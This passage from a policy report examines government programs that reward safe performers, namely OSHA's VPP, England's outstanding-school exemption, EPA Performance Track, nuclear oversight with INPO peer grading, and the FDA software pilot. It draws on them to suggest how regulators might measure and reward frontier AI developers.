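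Exempting a plant from inspections that prevent injuries means more injuries there, but it frees the inspector to visit another plant. Suppose an average plant has four injuries a year, a VPP plant has two, and an inspection prevents 9.4 percent of the injuries at either one. Visiting the average plant prevents about 0.38 injuries a year and visiting the VPP plant about 0.19, so OSHA should visit the average plant. That advantage disappears if the VPP plant really has four injuries and hides two, so the case for exemption depends on accurate injury data.

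VPP also uses up some of the time it saves. Each evaluation takes several people several days, and GAO warned that the program's growth was leaving fewer resources for checking other workplaces. Safety+Health's *OSHA seeks comment on ways to modernize and improve VPP* quotes a later OSHA statement that the program had stretched the agency's resources and made it harder to ensure the quality of applicants' safety systems.

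### The program in 2025 and 2026

The federal government nevertheless wants more companies to join VPP. In July 2025 the Labor Department announced that it would expand the program as part of an initiative on "self-audits", in which businesses check their own compliance. The department said in a press release, reported by Safety+Health, that participants could evaluate themselves regularly and avoid routine inspections. David Keeling, who now heads OSHA, has said that the agency should act as a facilitator rather than a cop.

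About 1,900 workplaces were taking part at the start of 2026, according to the BIC Magazine column *The future of OSHA's cooperative programs*. The internal review counted 2,447 in July 2011, including those in state-run versions, though the two counts may not cover the same sites. The column urged Congress to pass a bill that would make VPP permanent and guarantee its funding.

The manual that took effect in June 2026 added two honors. VPP Elite is for current members that have held Star status for at least 15 consecutive years, and VPP Emeritus is for former members that held it for at least 25, though both have other criteria too. The honors reward long membership, which is good evidence of safety only if OSHA removes sites whose safety declines. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reported that the participants' association supported the manual's stricter definition of a safety system.

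### England's outstanding schools

Ofsted's exemption went further than OSHA's because it had no scheduled re-evaluation. From 2012, mainstream schools graded outstanding, the highest of four grades, no longer had routine inspections. Ofsted could still inspect if it had concerns, for example about exam results or children's safety. Otherwise a school could advertise its grade indefinitely, and parents choosing a school had no newer grade to consult.

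The government ended the exemption in November 2020. In *A return to inspection* (2022), Ofsted reported on the first full school year of renewed inspections, 2021–22. Of the 370 formerly exempt schools it had fully inspected, 17 percent kept the outstanding grade, 62 percent fell to good, and 21 percent fell to one of the two lowest grades.

Ofsted began with the outstanding schools that had waited longest, on average about 13 years since their last inspection. Schools with more recent grades would probably have done better, so 83 percent is probably too high an estimate of the share of all outstanding schools that had deteriorated.

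Ofsted had also changed its inspection framework in 2019, giving more weight to what schools taught across the whole curriculum and less to test results. A school that had not changed could have lost its grade because inspectors were using different criteria. The schools had also just been through the pandemic closures.

Chance would also have lowered the grades. Inspectors grade some schools too high and others too low, so any top group will include some schools that were graded too high. Those schools are likely to get lower grades at the next inspection, even if their teaching hasn't changed.

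A change of emphasis can easily turn an outstanding school into a good one, but the fifth of schools that dropped below good fell by two or more grades, which suggests that many of them had real weaknesses. The old grade was also out of date after 13 years, because every pupil from the previous inspection had left and many schools would have had a new head and largely new staff.

### How quickly a rating goes out of date

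The English figures allow a rough estimate of how fast a grade loses its value. If schools lost the grade at a constant rate and 17 percent still had it after 13 years, about 13 percent of the remaining outstanding schools lost it each year, and half had lost it after about five years. But if the new framework alone would have taken the grade from half of the schools, the yearly loss from real decline would be only about 8 percent.

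| Years since the last inspection | Share still outstanding if all the loss was decline | Share still meeting the old standard if the new framework alone would have taken the grade from half of the schools |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 78% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 13 | 17% | 34% |

The last column leaves out the effect of the new framework and counts only schools that would still have met the old standard. Both estimates assume steady decline, but a real school may hold its standard for years and then lose it quickly under a new head. Even on the milder assumption, a third of the grades would be wrong after five years, the normal interval between visits to an established VPP site.

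Workplaces may change more slowly than schools, and annual reports and accident investigations can alert OSHA to problems between visits. But OSHA cannot tell from its records how long a VPP rating stays accurate. The 4 percent of participants with serious violations includes only those inspected after an accident, complaint or referral, so the true share could be much higher. An AI developer's rating may go out of date with its next release rather than after several years.

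An agency could measure the decline directly by inspecting a random sample of its exempt sites every year. GAO randomly sampled files rather than workplaces, and Ofsted started with the schools whose grades were oldest, so neither set of results shows how a typical exempt site was doing.

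## The EPA's Performance Track: a leadership club for polluting facilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces American pollution law, modeled its National Environmental Performance Track on OSHA's VPP. The program gave public recognition and lighter regulation to factories and other sites that promised to do more than the law required. EPA launched it on June 26, 2000, and ended it on May 14, 2009, according to the agency's *Notice To Terminate the National Environmental Performance Track Program* (2009). Researchers compared members with similar facilities outside the program, a comparison OSHA never made for VPP, and found that the two groups differed mainly in how much they valued the government's attention.

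### Rewarding leaders without defining them

In the late 1990s the EPA's Boston office ran a smaller program, StarTrack, in which outside auditors certified the environmental checks that companies made on themselves. Ira Leighton, who oversaw it, said the agency knew how to "define bad" but not "what a good performer looks like". Coglianese and Nash (2014) report his remark in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, a study that the EPA partly funded.

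The EPA went ahead with a national program without settling the question. Its officials pictured companies along a bell curve, with leaders at one end and laggards at the other. They planned to reward the leaders and send inspectors to the laggards, and they expected companies in the middle to improve to earn the same rewards. Braithwaite later hoped his pyramid of supports would have much the same effect.

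The EPA had planned a second, more demanding level, but officials could not decide what to expect of its members. Some also worried that a higher level would imply that existing members were not at the top. They dropped the idea, so every member held the same rank whatever its results.

A facility had to show four things to join:

- It had committed no environmental crime in the past five years and no significant civil violation in the past three.
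- It had a management system, meaning set procedures for choosing environmental goals, assigning responsibility for them and checking progress. From 2004, an independent auditor had to assess the system.
- It had improved on at least two environmental measures, and it had four goals for the next three years that went beyond legal requirements. Sites with fewer than 50 employees needed only one past improvement and two goals.
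- It kept its neighbors informed and responded to their concerns.

Facilities chose their own goals, and the EPA said only that these should be "significant". Staff and a contractor reviewed each 29-page application and searched enforcement records, but did not visit the facility as part of this review. The agency admitted 783 of 1,044 applicants and made about 250 site visits over the program's life. Members reported on their progress every year and had to reapply every three years.

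In return, members received a flag, a logo, press releases and meetings with senior officials. The EPA made them a low priority for routine inspections and let them store hazardous waste on site for two or three times the normal period. They could also report on some air pollution less often. In 2004 the agency estimated that these relaxed rules would save members a total of about $700,000 over three years, or less than $1,500 a year each. About half of the members held no major environmental permit, so relief from inspection was worth little to them. In a 2006 survey, members ranked the regulatory benefits last among twelve possible reasons for joining.

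### Were the members top performers?

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) found that the program had no clear plans connecting its activities with its goals and no measures to show whether it achieved the results it expected. It also found that only two of the 30 members it checked had met all their commitments within three years. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were "stretch goals" and that members had met more than half of the total.

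Both figures can be right. A facility with four goals and an independent 55 percent chance of meeting each one has only a 9 percent chance of meeting all four, so about three out of 30 such facilities would do so. The auditors' count makes the members look worse than they were. But neither figure is a good measure of performance, because an easy goal counted as much as a hard one.

The auditors also compared a random sample of members with their industry averages. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than the average, and 22 of 35 had a better compliance record. The EPA took this as confirmation that its members led their peers. However, beating the average is weak evidence of leadership, especially for pollution, where one heavy polluter can raise the average far above what most plants release. If nine plants release 10 tons each and a tenth releases 910, the average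 is 100 tons and nine of the ten plants beat it. In addition, 13 of the 35 members had a worse compliance record than average, even though the program admitted sites partly on their records.

Fei Yu, who worked with Coglianese and Nash, compared applicants the EPA had admitted with those that had been rejected or had withdrawn. In two of her three analyses, the admitted facilities released about three million pounds less toxic material a year than the others. Her data covered 1988 to 2002, mostly before the program began, so the gap mainly shows that the EPA picked the cleaner applicants. Yu found no statistically significant difference when she weighted the releases by their risk to health.

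Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, then ranked 129 members by health risk against all facilities that had to report toxic releases. It placed 64 percent of the members in the riskier half. The ranking did not adjust for plant size, so a large, well-run plant could rank poorly.

### Extroverts

These comparisons left open why some facilities joined and others did not. Coglianese, Nash and Jennifer Howard-Grenville randomly chose five members in one region and matched each with a facility that had never applied. The facilities in each pair were in the same industry and had similar workforce sizes, compliance histories and surrounding communities. They then interviewed the environmental managers of all ten facilities.

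The members' managers spoke of environmental excellence as part of their company's identity. Their bosses supported joining, and they saw membership as a form of advertising that would build trust with regulators and neighbors. Managers at the non-member plants wanted to obey the law, avoid accidents and get on with their work, and they saw little value in a partnership with the EPA. Nine of the ten plants had reduced their toxic releases, and the exception was a non-member.

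Five pairs are too few to settle whether members pollute less. The researchers also matched the plants on compliance history, so comparing them could not show whether members generally complied better. A larger survey drew replies from 153 facilities that had applied to the program and 525 chosen at random from four industries.

| Survey answer | Performance Track facilities | Other facilities |
|---|---|---|
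| Importance of government recognition (average rating) | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Frequency of asking community or environmental groups for their opinions (average rating) | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Active in another voluntary program | 75% | 31% |
| Importance of exemption from inspections (average rating) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Own environmental performance, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Areas in which the facility went beyond the law, out of 9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

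Coglianese and Nash conclude that the program attracted facilities that were "extroverts" but not necessarily leaders. The last two rows favor the members, but they rest on the facilities' self-reports, and a company that likes recognition may also describe itself generously. Only a third of the applicants and a fifth of the others replied. The EPA could not show that its members were top performers, but nobody showed that they were no better than other facilities.

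### The selection effect

The EPA also claimed that the program had made its members improve. In its final report, the agency credited them with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and cutting greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 366,948 metric tons of carbon dioxide. These totals may reflect the same selection effect as OSHA's injury figures, since the facilities that joined may already have been improving.

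Suppose a member cuts its water use by 12 percent over three years, while a similar plant outside the program cuts its use by 9 percent because water has become expensive. Only the 3-point difference could be due to the program, and even that may have another cause if the member applied because its managers had already approved new equipment and wanted credit for it. Matching plants by size and industry does not remove this problem, because a researcher cannot see what each plant was already planning.

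There are signs that this happened. Managers told the researchers that joining was easy because their facilities were already doing most of what the EPA asked. At one count, about 86 percent of members' goals concerned waste, energy, air emissions, water or materials. Improvements in these areas, except possibly air emissions, often save a company money, so many facilities would have had reason to make them anyway.

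The best remedy is to admit applicants by lottery. The EPA admitted 227 facilities in its first round. If it had admitted a random half of them and asked the rest to wait two years, it would have had a comparison group of more than 100 facilities that were just as keen to join.

In the survey, 52 percent of nonmembers had never heard of Performance Track, and another 26 percent knew only a little about it. The program therefore probably did little to inspire facilities outside it, as the bell-curve theory had predicted it would.

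### What defenders and critics said

Supporters could argue that the EPA learned from the program. Its staff visited 24 members in 2003 and found that 15 had substandard management systems. The agency asked facilities to withdraw and introduced the independent audit, after which such problems became less common. Coglianese and Nash add that facilities that welcome officials can teach them how an industry works, which could help the agency write new rules.

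Members also said the program had changed their culture. In *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program* (2009), a spokesman for a Lockheed Martin site in New Jersey told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the program had made companies think more about their effect on the environment. His site had begun using more recycled paper and turned several acres into a bird habitat. These gains were real but small, and had little to do with the pollution that the EPA mainly regulates.

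The program was cheap for a federal agency. It had about 18 staff at headquarters, out of an agency workforce of more than 17,000, and its annual budget reached $4.7 million. That is about $8,600 a year for each of its 548 members, several times what the relaxed rules were worth to a member.

Environmental groups objected more to the relaxed rules than to the praise. The Environmental Integrity Project, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, identified 14 members that appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years. The Inquirer found that members had paid $15.25 million in fines since 2003. DuPont paid $10.25 million of that, and the newspaper did not report what similar companies outside the program had paid. The newspaper also found that the EPA failed to verify whether members reached their goals, which is more damaging because it applies to the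 whole program.

RAND, a research organization, evaluated the program for the EPA. *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track* (Rudavsky, 2010) describes the program's success as mixed and advises the agency to keep looking for new approaches. The RAND team thought that losing the second level had done lasting harm, because facilities now earned their benefits by being admitted rather than by performing well.

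Larger rewards might not have saved Performance Track. Coglianese and Nash found that EPA voluntary programs offering larger rewards tended to have fewer members. Nearly 1,300 companies joined the 33/50 Program, which asked only for a letter promising to cut toxic chemicals and gave them a certificate. Only about 50 joined Project XL, which could waive almost any environmental rule. Intel's agreement under Project XL took 100 meetings. Officials who offer larger rewards expect more criticism if a member proves undeserving, so they demand more proof, and the extra work deters companies. The programs also differed in how many companies could have joined, so the pattern is only suggestive.

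### Why the EPA closed it

The Clinton administration created Performance Track, but it became a symbol of the Bush administration's preference for voluntary measures. Its budget quadrupled under Bush, and senior officials promoted it as a way to reduce greenhouse gases without forcing companies to do so. In December 2008 the Inquirer quoted Lisa Jackson, soon to be Barack Obama's choice to lead the EPA, calling it one of "those window-dressing programs". Jackson halted the program on March 16, 2009, less than two months after Obama took office.

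Her memorandum gave little evidence for the decision. It described the program as the product of "a different era", according to EPOnline's *Performance Track May Have Fallen Off Track*. It also allowed RAND's evaluation to continue, so she decided before she had the results. Some EPA staff also wanted to use the program's money and staff for ordinary regulation.

A senior official told the Inquirer that Performance Track "wasn't doing what it was created to do" and that the newspaper's investigation had influenced Jackson. But the inspector general had published similar criticism two years earlier and the EPA's previous leaders had kept the program, so the change of government explains the timing better than any new finding. The evidence was a good reason to withdraw the lighter inspections, since the EPA could not show that members deserved them, but a weaker reason to stop praising companies.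 By 2012 the agency had started a new award program for climate leadership.

### What an AI program would have to measure

A government that wanted to reward leading frontier developers would need the same information about developers that did not join the program. Yu could compare facilities only because the law required all large users of toxic chemicals to report their releases. An AI program would need a similar reporting requirement for every frontier developer, beginning before the first reward so that the agency knew where each company started.

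The reports should cover results as well as procedures. Independent testers could record how often they get past each model's safeguards against dangerous requests, repeating some tests every year. The agency could also record serious incidents and how long each company takes to fix a known fault. It should keep both totals and rates, because if a company's incidents rise from 10 to 15 while use of its models triples, the rate has halved but the public has suffered more harm.

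Before admitting a developer, the agency should ask which safety work the developer has already approved and paid for. It could then leave that work out of the program's results. It should also judge how difficult each goal is before accepting it, and check for itself whether the developer met the goal.

Even with good data, an agency rewarding AI developers would have a problem that the EPA did not have, which is too few companies to compare. Suppose six developers qualify, and the agency draws lots to reward three of them first. The clearest possible result would be that all three improve more than any of the other three, but this would happen by chance one time in 20 even if the reward had no effect. The agency would have to follow the same companies through several generations of models before it could say that the reward worked. Until then, it should offer only rewards that it can easily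 take back.

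## Nuclear power: lighter inspection and peer ratings for good plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, regularly inspects all of them, however good their records. A plant that performs well avoids only the extra inspections that weaker plants receive. The industry also rewards good plants through private grades, which the chief executives of all the nuclear companies see and which affect insurance premiums. The NRC publicly honored its best plants until 1999, when it stopped, partly because the companies disliked the honor.

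### Why the NRC stopped honoring its best plants

Until 1998 the NRC graded plants through the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). A licensee is a company licensed to run a reactor. Each assessment normally covered 18 months, according to the NRC's description of the program. A board at the regional office recommended a grade for each area of the plant's work, with Category 1 for superior performance. The NRC discussed the results with the company at a public meeting.

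Senior NRC managers also met twice a year to compare plants. They began these meetings after Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, lost the water supply to its steam generators in 1985. The managers put the plants that worried them most on a watch list and recognized superior performers. To qualify as superior, a plant needed Category 1 in every area, a sustained record and no adverse indicators since its last assessment. The agency's top staff official then sent the plant a letter, which the NRC put in its public files, but the agency issued no press release.

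Travers (1999), who held that post, asked the commissioners in *Recommendations Regarding the Senior Management Meeting Process* to end both the watch list and the recognition. The NRC had suspended SALP, so it no longer had grades on which to base the recognition. Several companies had also warned that leaving a plant off the list of superior performers, or later removing it, could hurt the plant's finances and public image. Travers added that the industry had become better at sharing good practices without the agency's help. Everyone who commented on the question during the public consultation opposed formal recognition. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) recorded the commissioners' approval on April 16.

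Braithwaite approved of letters of recognition, but a letter can do harm if investors and the public treat its absence as bad news. A company whose plant lost the honor would have had to explain what had gone wrong, even if the plant was still well above the legal standard, so an honor that can be lost is partly a sanction. However, regulated companies have their own reasons to dislike being ranked, and Travers gave no evidence on whether the letters had improved safety.

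The grades had other weaknesses. NRC staff found that the agency's assessments overlapped and used different criteria, and that neither the public nor the industry understood the results well. Commenters told the NRC that SALP was untimely and that the watch list was misleading and open to political pressure. One warned against counting workers' allegations in a plant's assessment, because workers might then raise fewer of them. The watch list did not always lead to improvement. Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on it for nearly eight of SALP's last ten years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*.

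### The Reactor Oversight Process

In 2000 the NRC replaced these grades with the Reactor Oversight Process, which rates every reactor every three months. The ratings use NRC inspectors' findings and nearly two dozen performance indicators that companies submit (Beyond Nuclear, *Reactor Performance*, 2024). One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours that the reactor runs. All plants collect the data using the same guideline, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association (NEI (2001) is the second revision).

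The NRC then gives each indicator and finding a color. For inspection findings, green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high, according to RadWaste Monitor. The NRC uses the colors to place the reactor in one of five columns in a table called the action matrix. A single white result moves a reactor out of the first column, and a single red one can put it in the fourth.

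| Column | Name | NRC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee response | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | Regulatory response | Extra inspection, managed by the regional office |
| 3 | Degraded performance | Further inspection, managed by the regional office |
| 4 | Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Headquarters becomes involved |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Headquarters takes charge |

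A cornerstone is an area of safety that the NRC tracks, such as preventing the events that start accidents or preparing for emergencies. The matrix makes the reward almost automatic. Companies know in advance which results will bring extra inspectors and which won't, so they have less to gain from lobbying over their own rating than when a board of officials chose it. They can still lobby over how the NRC defines the indicators and the colors.

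Plants in the first column still receive the baseline program, according to the NRC's summary of the matrix. No plant can avoid this minimum amount of inspection by performing well. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs have no such minimum between their scheduled evaluations, and England's outstanding schools had none at all.

Baseline inspection matters most when a plant's indicators miss something. Suppose 80 reactors are in the first column and four of them have a serious fault that no indicator shows. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding each fault in any year, they will on average find two in the first year and one more in the second. Without those inspectors, the NRC would learn of a fault only if the company reported it or something went wrong.

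Frequent ratings also make grades less likely to go out of date, as they did for outstanding schools. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that SALP rated a reactor about once every two years, while the newer process can detect a decline within months. But frequent ratings help only when the indicators or the inspectors pick up the decline.

### Private grades from other companies

The nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The best public account of its methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO sent about 20 people to each site every two years. A third were its own inspectors, a third were on loan from the nuclear industry for 18 to 24 months,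 and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks on site and watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, 40 to 50 percent a 2, and the rest a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant had to shut down, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear companies in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner afterward, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, the top grade. A former chief nuclear officer compared a 1 to an Academy Award, which is also what Braithwaite calls the top level of his pyramid of supports.

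The companies accepted this honor but opposed a much more modest one from the NRC. INPO told only chief executives and site managers the results, so a lower grade did not alarm investors. The grades also came with help, the part of the pyramid that most award schemes leave out. Executives who learned that another company was struggling could lend it experienced staff. INPO also shared useful lessons with every plant through a private website, without naming the plant each lesson came from.

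Peer pressure can be slow, however. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The company's answers did not satisfy INPO, which kept returning and writing letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. They had resisted their peers for years before the NRC's order, which suggests that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to close a plant.

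The oil-spill commission said INPO appeared to have made nuclear power safer, noting that plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s. But stricter regulation and better equipment could also have reduced shutdowns, and every American nuclear company belonged to INPO, so nobody could compare members with nonmembers.

### How much a good grade saves on insurance

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company owned by the firms it insures, underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear plants, according to a credit-rating agency quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). NEIL is allowed to see INPO's grades at least once a year, though it cannot keep copies. It charges less to insure sites with top grades.

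The oil-spill commission called the resulting financial incentive "tremendous" but gave no figure for the discount. One plant's policy suggests that the discount is small. The South Texas Project, which has two reactors, paid $3,254,500 for its first $500 million of cover for the year from April 2013, according to the policies it sent to the NRC (Clark 2014, *Nuclear Insurance Protection*). The policy's opening pages give this as a single sum, with no separate line for an INPO discount.

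If the best grade reduced that premium by 20 percent, the plant would save about $650,000 a year. A reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts and sells its power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the plant would lose more from one extra day's shutdown of one reactor than it would save in a year. South Texas also had two larger policies, which brought its total cover to $2.75 billion, so the full saving could be greater, but it would still be modest compared with the cost of a long shutdown.

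The stronger incentive is the risk of losing the insurance. A company that leaves INPO must tell NEIL at once and show how it will replace INPO's oversight. No company has ever left INPO, but the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss withdrawing cover if one did. Federal rules require plant owners to carry property insurance, so a company without it could not continue as before. The INPO grade probably affects behavior more through executives' reputations than through the price of insurance, while NEIL's main role in the system is to keep every company in INPO.

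NEIL can also ask its members for more money after large losses. For the South Texas policy, the most it could ask for was $32,545,000, ten times the premium. The owner of a well-run plant therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully other companies run theirs.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers making repairs at Davis-Besse found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's hot, high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the reactor from overheating.

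The cooling water, which contained boric acid, had leaked through cracks in one of the tubes that pass through the lid. The damage had developed over several years, while the plant's performance indicators were green and the NRC regarded it as a good performer.

No indicator measured the thickness of the lid. The NRC tracked leaks of cooling water, but this leak was too small to exceed the legal limit. Other signs were visible inside the plant. Rust particles clogged the filters of radiation monitors, and workers repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers. A photograph taken during refueling in 2000 showed rust-colored deposits on the lid. The company, FirstEnergy, treated these signs mainly as separate maintenance jobs and had not cleaned the lid well enough to inspect all of it.

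The NRC also had a more direct warning, because other plants had found cracks in similar tubes. In August 2001, the agency asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refueling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002.

Lighter inspection alone does not explain the failure, since Davis-Besse had the full baseline program and NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant. The NRC's own task force concluded later in 2002 that the agency, FirstEnergy and the industry had failed to follow up on what they knew from other plants, and that the NRC had not brought together the information it had about Davis-Besse. INPO's peer inspections had not exposed the damage either, and INPO's confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge how far its grades were wrong.

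A minimum level of inspection is therefore useful only if it covers the parts that could fail. In 2003 the NRC ordered plants with this type of reactor to inspect their lids on a set schedule, and it gave Davis-Besse a red finding for damage that had not shown up in the plant's ratings. The plant stayed shut until March 2004. FirstEnergy later paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC and $28 million to settle a criminal case over misleading statements about the lid. In 2006 the NRC revised its oversight process to focus more on safety culture, meaning whether managers and workers put safety ahead of production and act on warnings.

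### The pressure to inspect less

The industry has long wanted a lower minimum for inspections, and in about 2019 the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to cut baseline inspection hours. According to Power Magazine, the agency's staff replied that hours spent on reactor safety had already fallen since the oversight process began, while security inspections had grown substantially. The added burden on good plants had therefore come mostly from security inspections, which had little to do with the reactor itself.

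The institute also wanted the NRC to close white findings as soon as inspectors had finished following them up. Under the rules at the time, a finding counted against a plant for at least four quarters. The staff worried that an indicator could return to green before the company had corrected the cause. They proposed instead that a finding should stop counting once the plant had passed its extra inspection. A plant that got a white finding in January and passed the inspection in May could then return to the first column in May, rather than waiting until the following year. The proposal gives the company a reason to make repairs quickly, while still requiring proof that it has corrected the problem.

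The government has since added to the pressure. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 required the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks, with final rules and guidance due by November 2026. The order did not specify inspection hours, so its effect on the baseline program depends on which procedures the NRC cuts.

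Supporters of lighter inspection can point out that emergency shutdowns have fallen, and that both the companies and the NRC spend staff time on visits that find little. Inspectors might prevent more harm if they moved to weaker plants or newer reactor designs. Skeptics can reply that Davis-Besse also had good indicators, and that even the full inspection program missed the plant's most serious fault.

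Baseline inspections also produce many of the findings that decide a plant's rating. If a cut in inspection hours reduced the faults found from 60 in every 100 to 40, findings would fall by a third, and more plants would qualify for the first column without having become safer. The NRC could then mistake the effect of its cuts for an improvement in the industry.

The mistake would not show up in accident records for a long time. In its 2021 report to Congress on nuclear insurance, the NRC estimated a 5 percent chance of core damage over ten years, apparently for all American reactors combined. A better test would be to cut inspection hours at randomly chosen plants in the first column, then later send equally thorough inspection teams to those plants and the others in that column.

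### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the nuclear indicators. American reactors use similar technology and run for decades, so the NRC can compare their shutdowns and leaks from one quarter to the next. AI developers release new models often and test them in different ways. The safety plans and incident reports that California and New York require do not give a regulator a common set of measurements to put in a matrix like the NRC's.

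No law described so far puts government inspectors permanently inside a frontier developer. A nuclear inspector can walk into the control room and ask an operator why an alarm has sounded. An AI inspector would need similar access to test results, internal reports of failures and the engineers who work on a model before its release. Davis-Besse shows that inspectors also need the expertise to recognize a warning, and AI companies can outbid a public agency for the people who have it. INPO dealt with this problem by matching industry salaries. Nuclear companies paid for its budget, which was $99 million in 2010.

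AI developers also lack a shared insurer. Besides NEIL, nuclear plant owners belong to a pool that compensates the public after an accident anywhere in the country. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor's owner could owe up to about $158 million if the damage exceeded the first layer of insurance, according to an NRC background paper. A company with ten reactors could have to pay $1.58 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. The pool totals about $15 billion, while the NRC puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion, so even this pool makes plant owners responsible for only part of the worst possible harm. A government could create a similar pool for AI developers.

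Frontier developers share some of the nuclear companies' interest in each other's safety. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the industry is committed to INPO because it recognizes that any one company's actions affect them all. A serious AI accident could likewise bring new restrictions on every developer. But rivals could also gain the responsible company's customers, which nuclear companies could seldom expect because many had local monopolies when they founded INPO. AI developers would also be more reluctant than nuclear companies to let a competitor's engineers spend two weeks inside their laboratories. They could hire outside inspectors instead and, as INPO does, share the lessons without naming the company. With only a handful of developers, though, the others could often guess which one it was.

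An AI version of INPO would also have to stay separate from the industry's lobbyists. The oil-spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against regulation, had increasingly produced standards that almost any company could meet. A grade based on such standards would reward nearly everyone and give the leading companies little reason to improve.

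## Faster approval for trusted developers: the FDA's software pilot and AI model release

OSHA's worksites and the nuclear plants were already running when they earned lighter inspection, whereas faster approval comes before anyone has seen how the product performs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether many medical devices can be sold in the United States, tested the idea on medical software from 2017 to 2022. It concluded that evaluating the company could replace only part of the review, and that going further would require a new law. No American law requires AI developers to get permission before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the federal government began delaying and withdrawing models.

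### Certifying the company

Congress wrote the basic rules for medical devices in 1976, with hardware in mind. A company that sells an app for detecting irregular heartbeats may want to change it every few weeks, and a significant change can require a new application. The FDA responded with the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA drops PreCert report, new digital health guidances* (2022), the pilot was meant to certify companies and their internal processes rather than individual devices.

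Nine organizations took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They ranged from some of the world's largest corporations to Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes software for people with diabetes. The FDA stopped at nine because an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it collects the same information from ten or more people or companies.

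A company had to show excellence in five areas:

- Product quality: it develops, tests and maintains its software to a high standard.
- Patient safety: it puts safety first when it makes decisions.
- Clinical responsibility: it checks that the software works for patients and that they can understand it.
- Cybersecurity responsibility: it looks for security weaknesses and fixes them.
- Proactive culture: it looks for problems and learns from them before anyone complains.

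FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the plan's four steps. The FDA would appraise the company, then decide whether a product needed a review before sale. Any such review would skip whatever the agency already knew from the appraisal. After launch, the company would collect data on how the product performed in use. The FDA also planned two levels of certification. A company new to health software could release some low-risk products without review, and one with a strong record in the field could do the same with some moderate-risk products.

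In the trial appraisals, FDA staff met each company's engineers, security specialists and clinical experts, as well as employees from customer service and human resources. They looked at figures the company already kept, such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (updates it had to withdraw). Some companies could show only that they followed their written procedures. Others could explain which data they used to monitor safety, and the most mature could give an example of a product they had improved because of the data. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA said that it learned more from this evidence of results than from the procedures alone.

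However, the FDA began its appraisals without fixed criteria because it did not want to restrict the design too early. The results of the appraisals were too vague to support decisions about products. The EPA had a similar problem when it admitted "leaders" to Performance Track without defining the term, though the FDA was only running an experiment and exempted no one.

Using real-world data works better for software than for most products, because an app can report its own malfunctions and the company can replace a bad version overnight. But some failures go unnoticed. If a heart app misses a dangerous rhythm, the patient sees no warning and has nothing to report. The company may learn of the fault only if a doctor later finds the condition and tells the company.

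### The test against ordinary review

The FDA first ran a test on applications it had already decided, replacing some of the usual paperwork with a summary of the company's appraisal to see whether reviewers could work from that instead. It concluded that reviewers needed either a short statement that the company was certified, which they would accept without looking further, or a detailed report that they would study in depth. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered.

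The agency then tried the method on new applications from volunteers. Each product went through ordinary review, which alone decided whether it could go on sale. The FDA also prepared a "mock" application for each, based on the appraisal and a streamlined review, and compared the two. This design was better than any that OSHA or the EPA used, because the FDA could test both methods on the same products without adding risk for patients.

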